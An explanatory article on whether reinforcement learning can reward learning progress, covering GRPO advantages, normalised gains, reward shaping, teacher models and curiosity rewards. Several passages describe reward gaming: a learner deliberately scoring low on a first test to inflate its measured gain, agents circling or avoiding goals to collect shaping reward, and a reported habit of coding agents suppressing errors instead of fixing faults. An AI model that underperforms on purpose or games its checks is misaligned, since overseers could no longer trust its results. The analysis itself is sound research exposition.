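# Rewarding learning progress instead of task success in reinforcement learning: can it be specified and measured?

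## What is the difference between rewarding success and rewarding learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The system might play a game, move a robot or write text. It observes the state it is in, takes an action and receives a reward, and repeats this until the episode ends, such as when the game is over, the robot has run out of time or the answer is complete. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and is now almost always a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Each such change is called a policy update.

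In nearly all of this work, the reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game, distance to a target, or whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. The same result gets the same reward, whatever the system could do before. A reward for learning would instead depend on how much the system improves over a period of learning. For example, a student who gets 90 marks on every test would receive a higher reward for success than one who goes from 20 to 50, but a lower reward for learning.

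The idea predates today's language models. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber was already working on "artificial curiosity", in which a program earns reward for getting better at predicting its surroundings. Developmental robotics, a field that tries to have robots build up skills cumulatively as infants do, adopted the idea, and in 2004 Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed learning progress as a robot's internal reward. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) illustrate the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards with two students doing the same maths homework, one for the grade and the other out of interest. They also give a practical reason for using intrinsic rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* the player scores only after a long run of correct moves, so an agent that explores more or less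 at random never gets its first point and has nothing to learn from.

### How a success reward changes a model

The same problem arises with language models. Developers commonly train them on problems whose answers a program can check. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a simplified version of this training in which the model writes several answers to a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This training increases the probability that the current model solves a randomly drawn training problem.

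How hard the update pushes on each answer depends on the algorithm. A very common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the rule from the basic theory of policy updates. For a group of R answers with rewards r, the group-relative advantage of answer i is its own reward minus the group's average:

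$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} r_j$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Many versions, including the one in *F-GRPO* (2026), then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (about 0.43 here), which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so the words that helped solve the problem get no more credit than the rest.

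This calculation doesn't take past performance into account. Two correct answers out of eight today produce the same advantages whether the model got none or six right last week. Subtracting last week's success rate from all eight rewards would not turn this into a reward for learning, because the average would drop by the same amount and the advantages would not change.

### When every answer gets the same mark

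If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, however much computing the answers took. A problem affects the update most when half the answers are right. The absolute values of the undivided advantages (reward minus average) add up to 4 when four of the eight answers are right, 3 when two are, and 1.75 when one is. Mishra and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, since training automatically concentrates on problems at the edge of what the model can do.

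A large share of problems can fall outside that edge. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on maths problems, sampling a group of 16 answers for each problem. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, taught two Qwen models to call software tools and found that only around 20% of the prompts produced any useful signal, even though they had already removed overly easy and overly hard prompts from one of the two training sets.

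*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which a small Qwen model was trained only on 190 maths problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished. The remaining update came mostly from a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version, so it did not make the model more capable.

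Models do sometimes learn to solve problems in the always-fail group. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solved. Until then the reward is zero at every step, even when the model is getting closer. This is the strongest argument from missing signal for rewarding learning. Work on an easier problem may later make the hard one solvable, but a success reward on the hard problem gives that work no credit when the model does it.

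Still, the missing signal alone is a fairly weak argument, because simpler repairs exist. Zhu and colleagues found that when the model is about to start solving a problem, more of its uncertainty falls in the first fifth of its failed answers. They rank failed answers by this share and give them graded advantages accordingly. On one set of competition problems from 2024, the share that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10 percentage points. Feng and colleagues penalise confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones, and beat ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues take problems that the model always solves and skip them for an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training problems). This is usually safe because, for most of training, a prompt with only right answers in one epoch had a more than 80% chance of the same in the next. These repairs make the success reward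 less wasteful, but none of them measures whether the model has learned anything.

### The proposal to reward the ability to learn

The other complaint about success rewards is more fundamental and can't be fixed the same way. Two models that solve the same training problems have the same average success rate, even if only one of them could learn an unfamiliar subject quickly.

Rafael Rafailov, a reinforcement learning researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, made this complaint at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco on October 21, 2025. According to VentureBeat, he said that current training gives a model one very hard problem, rewards the model for solving it, and then throws away any abstractions or theorems found along the way, so the model has to find them again for the next problem. He attributed a common habit of coding agents to the same narrow objective: they wrap doubtful code in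 a construct that suppresses errors, which lets them finish the feature without fixing the fault. He offered no experiment to support this explanation.

He proposed instead giving the model an advanced graduate textbook and having it work through the first chapter, then the exercises one by one, then the second chapter, as a student would. He would reward models for "their progress, their ability to learn, and their ability to improve" rather than for the number of problems they solved. He thought that most of the core architecture was already in place, but that the right data and objectives were missing. He tied the plan to meta-learning, or learning to learn, which he said already worked at small scale. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual aim of meta-learning in reinforcement learning as a policy that can adapt to any new task from some family of tasks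 with as little data as possible.

The textbook example leaves open what earns the reward. The reward could be the model's score on the last chapter's exercises. That would still reward success, but the model could probably earn it only by learning from the earlier chapters. Alternatively, the reward could be the difference between the model's scores on those exercises before and after it reads the book. Rafailov's words support both readings, since he also spoke of training environments in which learning and adaptation are "necessary for success". The two designs behave very differently once a model starts to optimise against them, because a poor score on the first test raises the reward in the before-and-after design, while the last-chapter design has no first test.

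### Three things that people call progress

Researchers use "progress" to mean at least three different things. In robotics it mostly means getting closer to the goal within one episode. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of systems that estimate how far along a task is, usually from camera images. Some learn this from recordings of successful runs, on the assumption that later frames are nearer to completion. Others compare the scene before and after an action and predict whether the action helped or undid earlier work. These rewards are useful because a single success-or-failure signal at the end gives a robot little guidance on a long task. But they still reward success, only in smaller steps, so they are a separate subject from rewards for learning. A robot that had already loaded the same dishwasher flawlessly ten thousand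 times would get the full progress reward on the next run without learning anything.

A system can also improve from one attempt to the next while its weights stay fixed, by keeping notes or a record of what happened earlier and acting on them. For language agents that work this way, *Meta-TTL* (2026) optimised a set of written instructions about how to learn from previous attempts, at a one-time cost of about $30–70 per benchmark, and then applied them to all the test tasks with no further training. One instruction is to find out why an agent keeps repeating a forbidden action despite the guidance, instead of simply giving it the same advice again. The agent's fifth attempt may be much better than its first, but if the record is deleted, the improvement is lost. Rafailov had something like this in mind when he said that for today's models "every day is their first day of the job".

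In ordinary training, lasting improvement comes from updating the weights. It persists after the episode ends, but it is slower to produce and harder to measure. Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen model repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and tracked which ones it could solve at least once. In one stretch of training, averaged over three runs, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. Counting only the newly solved problems would have greatly overstated the progress, because the net gain was four.

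The last two meanings both count as learning, and a reward could target either. Meta-reinforcement learning often combines them by changing the weights during training so that the system later improves faster across attempts, when the weights are fixed.

### Who receives the reward

The reward for a learner's improvement can go to the learner itself, to a scheduler, or to a teacher. A scheduler is the part of a training system that picks which tasks the learner practises. Some schedulers are simple rules that involve no reward, such as skipping prompts that the model has recently solved every time. *LEEPS* (2026) describes a more elaborate one, which draws a large pool of candidate problems at each step and tries to select those that will give a mixture of right and wrong answers, without making extra attempts to find out. Rewarding a scheduler for learning would mean crediting it with the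 learner's improvement on the tasks it picked. A teacher produces the material itself, by writing problems or explanations or by talking to the learner, and its reward would come from how much better the learner then does.

The choice of who receives the reward matters because a gain is a later score minus an earlier one, and the learner, scheduler and teacher can influence those scores in different ways. A model that could score 60 today and 70 after training has a gain of 10. If it deliberately scores 20 today, its gain is 50, though it has learned no more. A learner that receives the reward therefore has an incentive to lower its baseline, the earlier score. A scheduler doesn't take the test, so it can't lower the baseline by answering badly, but it can still favour tasks on which the learner happened to start low. A teacher doesn't take the test either, but if it also writes the questions,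 it can fill the later test with exactly what it has just drilled.

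## How can improvement be written as a reward?

Suppose a learner takes a test before training and an equivalent test after each update. Let $m_0$ be its score before training, $m_1$ its score after the first update, and so on up to $m_T$ after the last, on a scale from 0 (nothing right) to 1 (everything right). Several formulas can turn these scores into a single reward, and the choice of formula affects which learner ranks highest.

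The most obvious is the raw gain, $m_T - m_0$. It favours learners that start low, since a learner at 0.80 can gain at most 0.20. Physics teachers ran into this problem when they compared courses. Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, collected before-and-after test results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. The classes' average starting scores ranged from about 18% to 71%. To compare them, Hake divided each class's gain by the largest gain it could have made, which gives the normalised gain:

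$$g = \frac{m_T - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

In Hake's data, physics classes with higher starting scores tended to have smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49) and higher final scores (+0.55). The normalised gain was almost unrelated to the starting score (+0.02), so it gave a fairer comparison. The formula doesn't guarantee that this will also be true for a neural network. When the starting score is near the maximum, small changes in score also produce large changes in the normalised gain. A learner that goes from 0.98 to 0.99 has a normalised gain of 0.5, and one that slips from 0.98 to 0.96 has a normalised gain of −1.

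Progress can also be measured as the slope of the learning curve, which uses all the tests instead of the two used by each gain. *PAC* (2026), a method for choosing which tasks a language model trains on, fits a straight line by least squares to each task's average reward over a recent stretch of training. The steepness of the line is the task's progress. The fit covers many steps because a single batch may contain too few samples from some tasks for a reliable average.

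The area under the learning curve favours learners that score well early and continue to do so. For evenly spaced tests, it amounts to the average score over the whole period. The score after training, $m_T$, does not depend on earlier scores.

Two hypothetical learners each train for ten updates and improve at a steady rate. Learner A goes from 0.80 to 0.84, and learner B from 0.20 to 0.50.

| Reward | Learner A | Learner B | Higher reward |
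|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 0.04 | 0.30 | B |
| Normalised gain | 0.20 | 0.375 | B |
| Slope (per update) | 0.004 | 0.030 | B |
| Average score (area) | 0.82 | 0.35 | A |
| Score after training | 0.84 | 0.50 | A |

Different measures of improvement can also produce different rankings. If A had reached 0.90, its normalised gain would have been 0.50, higher than B's, but its raw gain would still have been only a third of B's.

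Unlike the gains, the area also depends on when the learner improves. Suppose two learners both go from 0.20 to 0.50 over four updates, but one makes the whole jump in the first update and the other makes it in the last. They have the same raw gain, normalised gain and fitted slope, but their average scores over the five tests are 0.44 for the early improver and 0.26 for the late one.

### Step-by-step gains add up to the final score

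A trainer could pay for the gain after each update instead of waiting until the end. The payments add up to

$$(m_1-m_0)+(m_2-m_1)+\dots+(m_T-m_{T-1}) = m_T-m_0$$

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. A learner that scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 receives rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. These total 0.5, the same as 0.7 − 0.2.

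If no agent that receives the reward can change $m_0$, then $m_0$ is a constant, and subtracting it from every possible outcome does not change their order. Whatever maximises the gain therefore also maximises the final score. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about training runs of a fixed length. In the table, raw gain and final score rank A and B in opposite orders because the two learners have different baselines. For learner B alone, the training that produces the largest gain also produces the highest score. The choice between the two rewards matters when something has to choose between different starting points, such as a scheduler deciding which task to practise.

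Group-relative training cancels a shared baseline, as it did with last week's success rate, and the same happens when a teacher's reward is its student's gain. Suppose a teacher model writes four different lessons for one student. Four copies of the student, all starting at 0.20, train on one lesson each and end at 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The best lesson's advantage is +0.15 whether the trainer uses gains (0.30 against an average of 0.15) or final scores (0.50 against an average of 0.35). For any group of R samples with the same baseline,

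$$(m_i - m_0) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}(m_j - m_0) = m_i - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} m_j$$

The normalised gain divides every reward in the group, and therefore the group's standard deviation, by the same headroom, $1 - m_0$. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation therefore produce the same advantages as before. Versions that skip this step give more weight to groups that started near the top of the scale. The baseline affects the comparison between samples only if it differs within the group, for example because each sample includes its own first test. It can then differ through luck or because the learner answered badly on purpose.

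What makes a reward one for learning is therefore the timing of the test. A success reward scores the answer that the model has just given. A reward for learning scores what the learner can do after an update, and gives the credit to whatever led to the update, such as the exercise it practised, the explanation it read or the way it explored. (For a system that learns by keeping notes from one attempt to the next, the change in the notes plays the part of the update.)

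*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes an algorithm that rewards learning without subtracting an earlier score from a later one. A game-playing agent trains on the game's score plus a bonus from a second network. After each update, the algorithm estimates how slightly different bonuses would have changed the updated agent's game score, and adjusts the bonus network in the direction that would have raised it. The bonuses therefore count as good only if the agent plays better after training on them. Strictly, the estimate requires a new game after each update, but to save data the algorithm reuses the old game and corrects for the fact that an earlier policy played it. Adding the bonuses improved results on most, but not all, of the games and simulated movement tasks tested.

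### Three ways to break the equivalence

Rewarding gain has the same optimum as rewarding final score only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the baseline is fixed, a fall in the score lowers the reward as much as an equal rise raises it, and early and late gains count equally.

A learner that takes the first test itself can lower its baseline by answering badly on purpose, and dividing by headroom does not remove the incentive. For a learner that could go from 0.60 to 0.70, scoring 0.20 on the first test raises the normalised gain from 0.25 to 0.625. Doing badly on later tests does not help. If the same learner drops from 0.60 to 0.20 halfway through training, it loses 0.40 in reward and only regains that amount when it recovers. But if the trainer starts a new record for each training period and ignores the old one, the learner can benefit from doing badly on the first test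 of every period.

Rewarding only rises in score creates a different loophole. For the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, a reward that ignores falls totals 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although the learner ended only 0.5 above where it started. The extra 0.1 rewards relearning what it had forgotten. A learner could repeatedly drop from 0.5 to 0.4 and recover, gaining another 0.1 with each recovery. Eight recoveries would give it a reward of 0.8, the same as improving from 0.2 to a perfect score of 1.

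Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a physical version of this from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The rider circled near the starting point, because it earned the reward during the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

Penalizing falls in score is not enough if the penalty is the wrong size. For students whose scores have no consistent scale, such as players of different Atari games, Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a reward of +1 for any rise and −1 for any fall. A student that climbs from 0.4 to 0.5 in ten small steps and then falls back to 0.4 in one step would receive a total reward of +9 per cycle.

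Rewarding only new record scores also avoids penalizing falls, and it doesn't reward relearning. The best score so far in the example is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and then 0.7, so the rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which again total 0.5. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested this idea on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to leave it. When they rewarded the car for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. When they rewarded changes in that distance, avoiding the goal no longer gave it an advantage, but it learned no faster than with no extra reward, possibly because rolling back was penalized. Rewarding increases in a smoothed record distance got it to the goal sooner. They also proved that if such a record has an upper limit, the distortion eventually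 becomes negligible, because the record can't keep rising. When the score measures learning, the drawback is that forgetting isn't penalized after the record is set. A learner that peaks at 0.7 and finishes at 0.4 keeps the full reward. A lucky test result can also set a record.

The last condition fails when an algorithm discounts future rewards, as reinforcement learning algorithms commonly do. A reward t steps away then counts for only $\gamma^t$ times its size, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, and the scores in the middle no longer cancel. With γ = 0.9, a learner that jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first update and then stops improving receives 0.30. Another learner that stays at 0.2 for five updates and reaches 0.6 in the sixth ends up better but receives only $0.9^5 \times 0.4$, or about 0.24. Discounting also slightly rewards cramming. A learner that goes from 0.2 to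 0.5 and straight back to 0.2 gains 0.30 and loses 0.27, for a net reward of 0.03.

When γ = 0, only the next gain counts. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Muslimani, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the 2022 paper, illustrates the drawback with the step size, which sets how far each update moves the learner's weights. On a simple problem with noisy data, choosing each step size for the largest immediate improvement can lead to a much worse final result than planning the whole sequence.

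### Learning progress as reward shaping

Discounting has a standard remedy, which comes from work on a different problem. Trainers often add extra rewards to a task's own reward to guide a system towards success, a practice known as reward shaping. The bicycle rider shows how this can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be its closeness to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

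$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of Φ, and that any other modification, apart from rescaling the task's reward, changes which policy is best in at least one task.

Learning progress fits this form if the state is the learner itself and the potential is its test score. Without discounting, F is simply the raw gain. With discounting, the extra γ makes the scores in the middle cancel again. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that over an episode of N steps the shaping rewards add up to

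$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 with γ = 0.9, the three rewards are 0.25, −0.14 and 0.23. Their discounted sum is 0.31, which equals $0.9^3 \times 0.7 - 0.2$.

Grześ points out that the starting term is harmless because it doesn't depend on any action. That assumption fails if a learner can deliberately do badly on the first test. The end term does depend on what the system did, so it can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state that gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, or in one that gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, shaping makes the second look far better. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this problem.

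Setting the last score to zero would defeat the purpose if learning progress were the only reward, because the total would always be $-m_0$, however much the learner improved. Learning progress therefore has to keep the last score when it is the only reward, and that score is then what it rewards. When it is added to another reward, the last score can be set to zero, and learning progress then guides the learner along the way without changing the goal.

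Many reinforcement learning systems estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a system with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates include the potential. Shaping a teacher's reward with its student's progress therefore guides the teacher as if its initial reward estimates were higher when the student is better.

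The choice of potential still affects how much guidance each gain provides. Lewandowski and colleagues note that improving a classifier is much harder when it is already good, and propose basing the potential on the logarithm of the remaining headroom. The reward for going from m to m′ is $\log\frac{1-m}{1-m'}$. (The formula in their 2022 paper has the opposite sign, which would punish improvement.) Learner A gets 0.22 and learner B 0.47. This reward equals $-\log(1-g)$, where $g$ is Hake's normalised gain, but unlike $g$ it adds up correctly over several tests. If B takes an extra test at 0.35 on the way from 0.20 to 0.50, its two normalised gains add up to about 0.42 instead of 0.375, so more frequent testing alone would increase the reward.

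### The learner has to be part of the state

Rewarding improvement requires using the learner as the state. In the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that ignores the agent's previous experience, but a reward for learning has to depend on that experience. The same lesson on fractions might raise a student's score by 0.3 the first time and by nothing the second. A teacher that sees only the lesson would see the reward change for no visible reason, and could not learn when the lesson is worth giving.

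Lidayan and colleagues deal with this by including everything the learner has observed in the state. A policy for this larger problem is a complete learning algorithm, because it specifies what to do after every possible history. They proved that shaping the reward with differences in potential does not change which learning algorithm is best, even when the potential depends on the whole history. In one experiment, an outer loop trained a small network to choose between two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, with ten pulls per game. The researchers counted the pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. The network learned faster and still reached the best strategy when they used this count as a potential, but adding the count directly as a bonus made it stick with the first machine to pay out, even when that was the worse one.

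For most learners, the full history is too long to use, but a test score leaves out too much. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the way rewards were assigned in a model's earlier training changed how fast it learned later. Two models with the same scores could need different amounts of further training, and a model with better scores could learn more slowly than one with worse scores. It is not yet known whether this holds for large models. If it does, a teacher that uses only scores will mispredict the effect of its next lesson.

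*Reinforcement Teaching* put these pieces together for small networks. The state is the student's weights. The teacher's action changes something about the student's training, such as where in a maze it starts or how large its next step is. The student trains, takes the test again, and the teacher receives

$$r = -\mathbb{1}[m < m^*] + (m' - m)$$

The first term is −1 for every step that begins with the student's score m below a target m\*. The second is the student's gain over the step. Lewandowski and colleagues argue from the 1999 theorem that adding the gain leaves the best teaching policy unchanged. This is only roughly true, because they don't set the final score to zero and their gain omits the discount factor, even though the teacher that chose step sizes used γ = 0.99. Neither omission should matter much in the step-size experiments, where the score is an accuracy between 0 and 1.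 The missing factor changes the reward by at most 0.01 per step, and final scores can differ by at most 1, which equals the penalty for one step.

The student's raw weights are a poor input for the teacher, since even a small student had about 19,000 of them. The researchers instead gave the teacher a sample of inputs together with the student's outputs, which a network called a parametric-behaviour embedder condensed into a short summary. In Four Rooms, a small navigation task, the area under the student's learning curve was 26.5 when the teacher received the summary and 2.1 when it received the raw weights. Replacing the learning-progress reward with the step penalty alone lowered the area from 26.5 to 20.3 in Four Rooms, and from 34.6 to 16.5 on a task with a simulated robot arm. These are averages over ten runs, and the results without learning progress varied widely.

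The teacher also behaved sensibly in Muslimani and colleagues' maze experiment, first starting the student close to the goal and then moving the starting point further away as the student improved. A teacher trained on artificial data to choose step sizes beat the best constant step size on two simple image datasets but not on CIFAR, which is harder.

This design also avoids the baseline problem. Every teaching episode begins with a new, untrained student whose score the algorithm records as 0, and the student receives no reward for progress. The student is always tested on the target task, whatever the teacher chose for practice. However, each episode requires a full student training run. The Four Rooms teacher needed 90 of these runs and the maze teacher 300, which was practical only because the students were tiny.

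## Can an agent be rewarded for predicting the world better than before?

An agent that explores an unfamiliar place alone has no teacher to test what it has learned, but its own predictions can serve as a test. Besides its policy, such an agent has a network, called a dynamics model or world model, that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. At each step, the prediction can be compared with what the agent then observes. The policy receives the reward for what the world model learns.

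The simplest reward of this kind equals the size of the model's prediction error, not its improvement, so the policy learns to go where the model predicts badly. This makes sense in a world without randomness, where a large error means that the model still has something to learn. As the model learns, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991 and, in the same year, proposed rewarding the fall in error instead, a difference that matters when the world contains randomness.

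### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a television showing static, because no model can predict the next frame and the error never shrinks. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measures how much this harms learning in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows its own fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, which a model can learn. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the border, and after 35,000 steps the paper tests its world model on the left half only.

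A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on any pattern. The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its model finished with an error of 7.11 on the learnable half, no better than predicting 0.5 everywhere. An agent that wandered at random finished at 2.35. (Both figures are averages over five runs.)

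Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, found the same failure in tasks that resemble scientific measurement. In one, a policy chose where to measure an unknown surface, and some squares of a checkerboard gave noisier readings than others. A policy rewarded for surprise chose the noisy squares. As its reward rose during training, its predictions of the surface got worse, and they ended up less accurate than those of a policy that measured at random. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, rewarding surprise worked about as well as training directly on the final test, but it did worse than random guessing once the researchers added a colour that scrambled the feedback.

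### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty reducible (or epistemic) if more data can remove it, and irreducible (or aleatoric) if no amount of data can. Surprise does not distinguish the two kinds, as an example with three coins shows. Before the first flip of each coin, the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so either result has a surprise of −log₂(0.5), or 1 bit.

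| Coin | Surprise | Drop in surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and the agent knows it | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Favours one side 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Always lands on the same side, but the agent doesn't know which | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drop in surprise is how much less surprising the same result would be once the agent has updated its beliefs. For the 90% coin, one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82, and log₂(0.82/0.5) is 0.71. Information gain measures how far the beliefs themselves move:

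$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_w p_{\text{after}}(w)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}(w)}{p_{\text{before}}(w)}$$

Here w is one of the two possible worlds, "mostly heads" or "mostly tails". Seeing one head moves the agent's beliefs from 50:50 to 90:10, a gain of 0.53 bits.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that for an ideal Bayesian predictor, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, expected surprise equals information gain plus irreducible randomness. For the 90% coin, the information gain is 0.53 and the randomness is 0.47. A reward for surprise therefore includes all of the randomness. They also proved that in a series of separate experiments, where each result depends only on the action and on fixed hidden facts, the drop in surprise is on average at least as large as the information gain. A reward for the drop in surprise is somewhat too high for the 90% coin, but it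 is zero for the fair coin.

To limit the computation needed for these rewards, they used a sequence model that adapts its predictions to its input without weight updates. In the checkerboard task, the drop in surprise did as well as a reward based directly on the quality of the final predictions. Their second reward, which measures how much an observation improves the predictions of all later observations, did equally well. On average, this second reward never exceeds the information gain.

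The result does not extend to worlds in which each observation also depends on the previous one. In those worlds, provably no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every case. For example, knowing where a robot is now helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even without learning anything about how the robot works.

### A fall in error needs a new observation

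An agent earns no reward for predicting a fair coin because an ideal predictor's beliefs about it no longer change. The predictions of a neural network trained with a fixed step size keep changing, so it is important to measure the fall in error on the right observation.

Suppose a model predicts the value of a single pixel, which is either black (0) or white (1). Its prediction starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each observed value. If the first observation is white, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, which gives a reward of 0.0475. This first reward is the same whether the pixel is always white or is random static. If the pixel is always white, the rewards shrink as the prediction approaches 1 and add up to 0.25, but with static they never stop, because each update moves the prediction towards the frame just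 observed.

On a new frame, the two pixels immediately get different rewards. The white pixel's reward is still 0.0475. The static pixel is equally likely to be black or white, so its expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.2525, and its expected reward is −0.0025. Over a long run, its reward averages zero.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the version that rewards the drop in error on the observation the model has just trained on. It did far better than rewarding the error itself, but its final error of 2.94 was worse than the 2.35 from random wandering. Random wandering is a strong baseline in this grid, which has no walls, so the result doesn't show that the reward is useless elsewhere. They attribute the failure to the high variance of a single measurement. The pixel example suggests that the reward is also biased, since static keeps producing a small reward on every visit.

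### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, proposed a reward that measures progress on new observations, which they call Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks besides the policy. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how large the error of the dynamics model's previous version would have been, given the current observation and action. Training repeats the following cycle:

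1. The agent acts, and the current dynamics model predicts the next observation. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared error over all pixels.
2. The algorithm adds this error to a short queue, along with the observation and action, and stores the full transition in a separate buffer.
3. The reward is the error model's estimate minus the current error. It is zero until the queue is full.
4. The policy trains on the game's own reward, if there is one, plus a weighted share of this reward.
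5. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the buffer and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue date from before the update, so the error model stays one version behind.

In symbols, with g for the error model, o for observations and a for the action,

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}(o_{t+1}, \hat{o}_{t+1})$$

Suppose the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.10 in a corridor and the updated dynamics model achieves 0.05. With natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. In front of the television, the error model predicts 0.25 and the dynamics model's error is about 0.25, so the reward is about zero. Because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two errors, halving an error of 0.002 gives the same reward as halving an error of 0.10.

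Oddly, the design rewards the action that visits a place where the last update improved the model's predictions, not the earlier actions that collected the data for that update. This assumes that the model will keep improving where it has just improved. The assumption is often reasonable, but the connection between action and learning is looser than in the teaching experiments, where the teacher's action comes before the gain it is credited with.

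Hou and colleagues argue against the more obvious design, which keeps the old dynamics model and runs both versions on the new observation, because a single comparison can be negative even though the model has learned something. Suppose an outcome averages 0.8, the old model predicted 0.5 and the new one predicts 0.7. If the outcome happens to be 0.4, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and the reward is −2.2, although the new model is better. The error model replaces the old model's error on this one observation, which was low by chance, with an average.

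However, using the average makes the reward noisier. If both versions make the same prediction about static, a direct comparison gives exactly zero on every frame, whereas LPM's reward is zero only on average because the current error still varies randomly from frame to frame.

### Does the reward rise with information gain?

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Their theorem is about a set of candidate models θ, with beliefs about which is right, and a batch of data D. It assumes that a model's fit to the data depends only on its mean squared error, through log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, where c is positive. The reward in the theorem is the average log error of models drawn from the earlier beliefs, minus the log error of a model fitted to the data. They prove that

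$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG}$$

and that, under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The inequality sets a minimum for the reward, but it does not show that the reward is "monotone", meaning that more information gain always brings more reward. A small example that satisfies the theorem's assumptions shows that it is not. The example has four equally likely models, with c = 1 and logarithms to base 2. One batch of data makes two of the models 1,024 times likelier than the other two, which gives an information gain of 0.99 bits and a reward of 5. Another batch makes a single model 32 times likelier than each of the other three, which gives a higher information gain of 1.44 bits but a reward of only 3.75. An agent that maximises this reward would choose the less informative batch.

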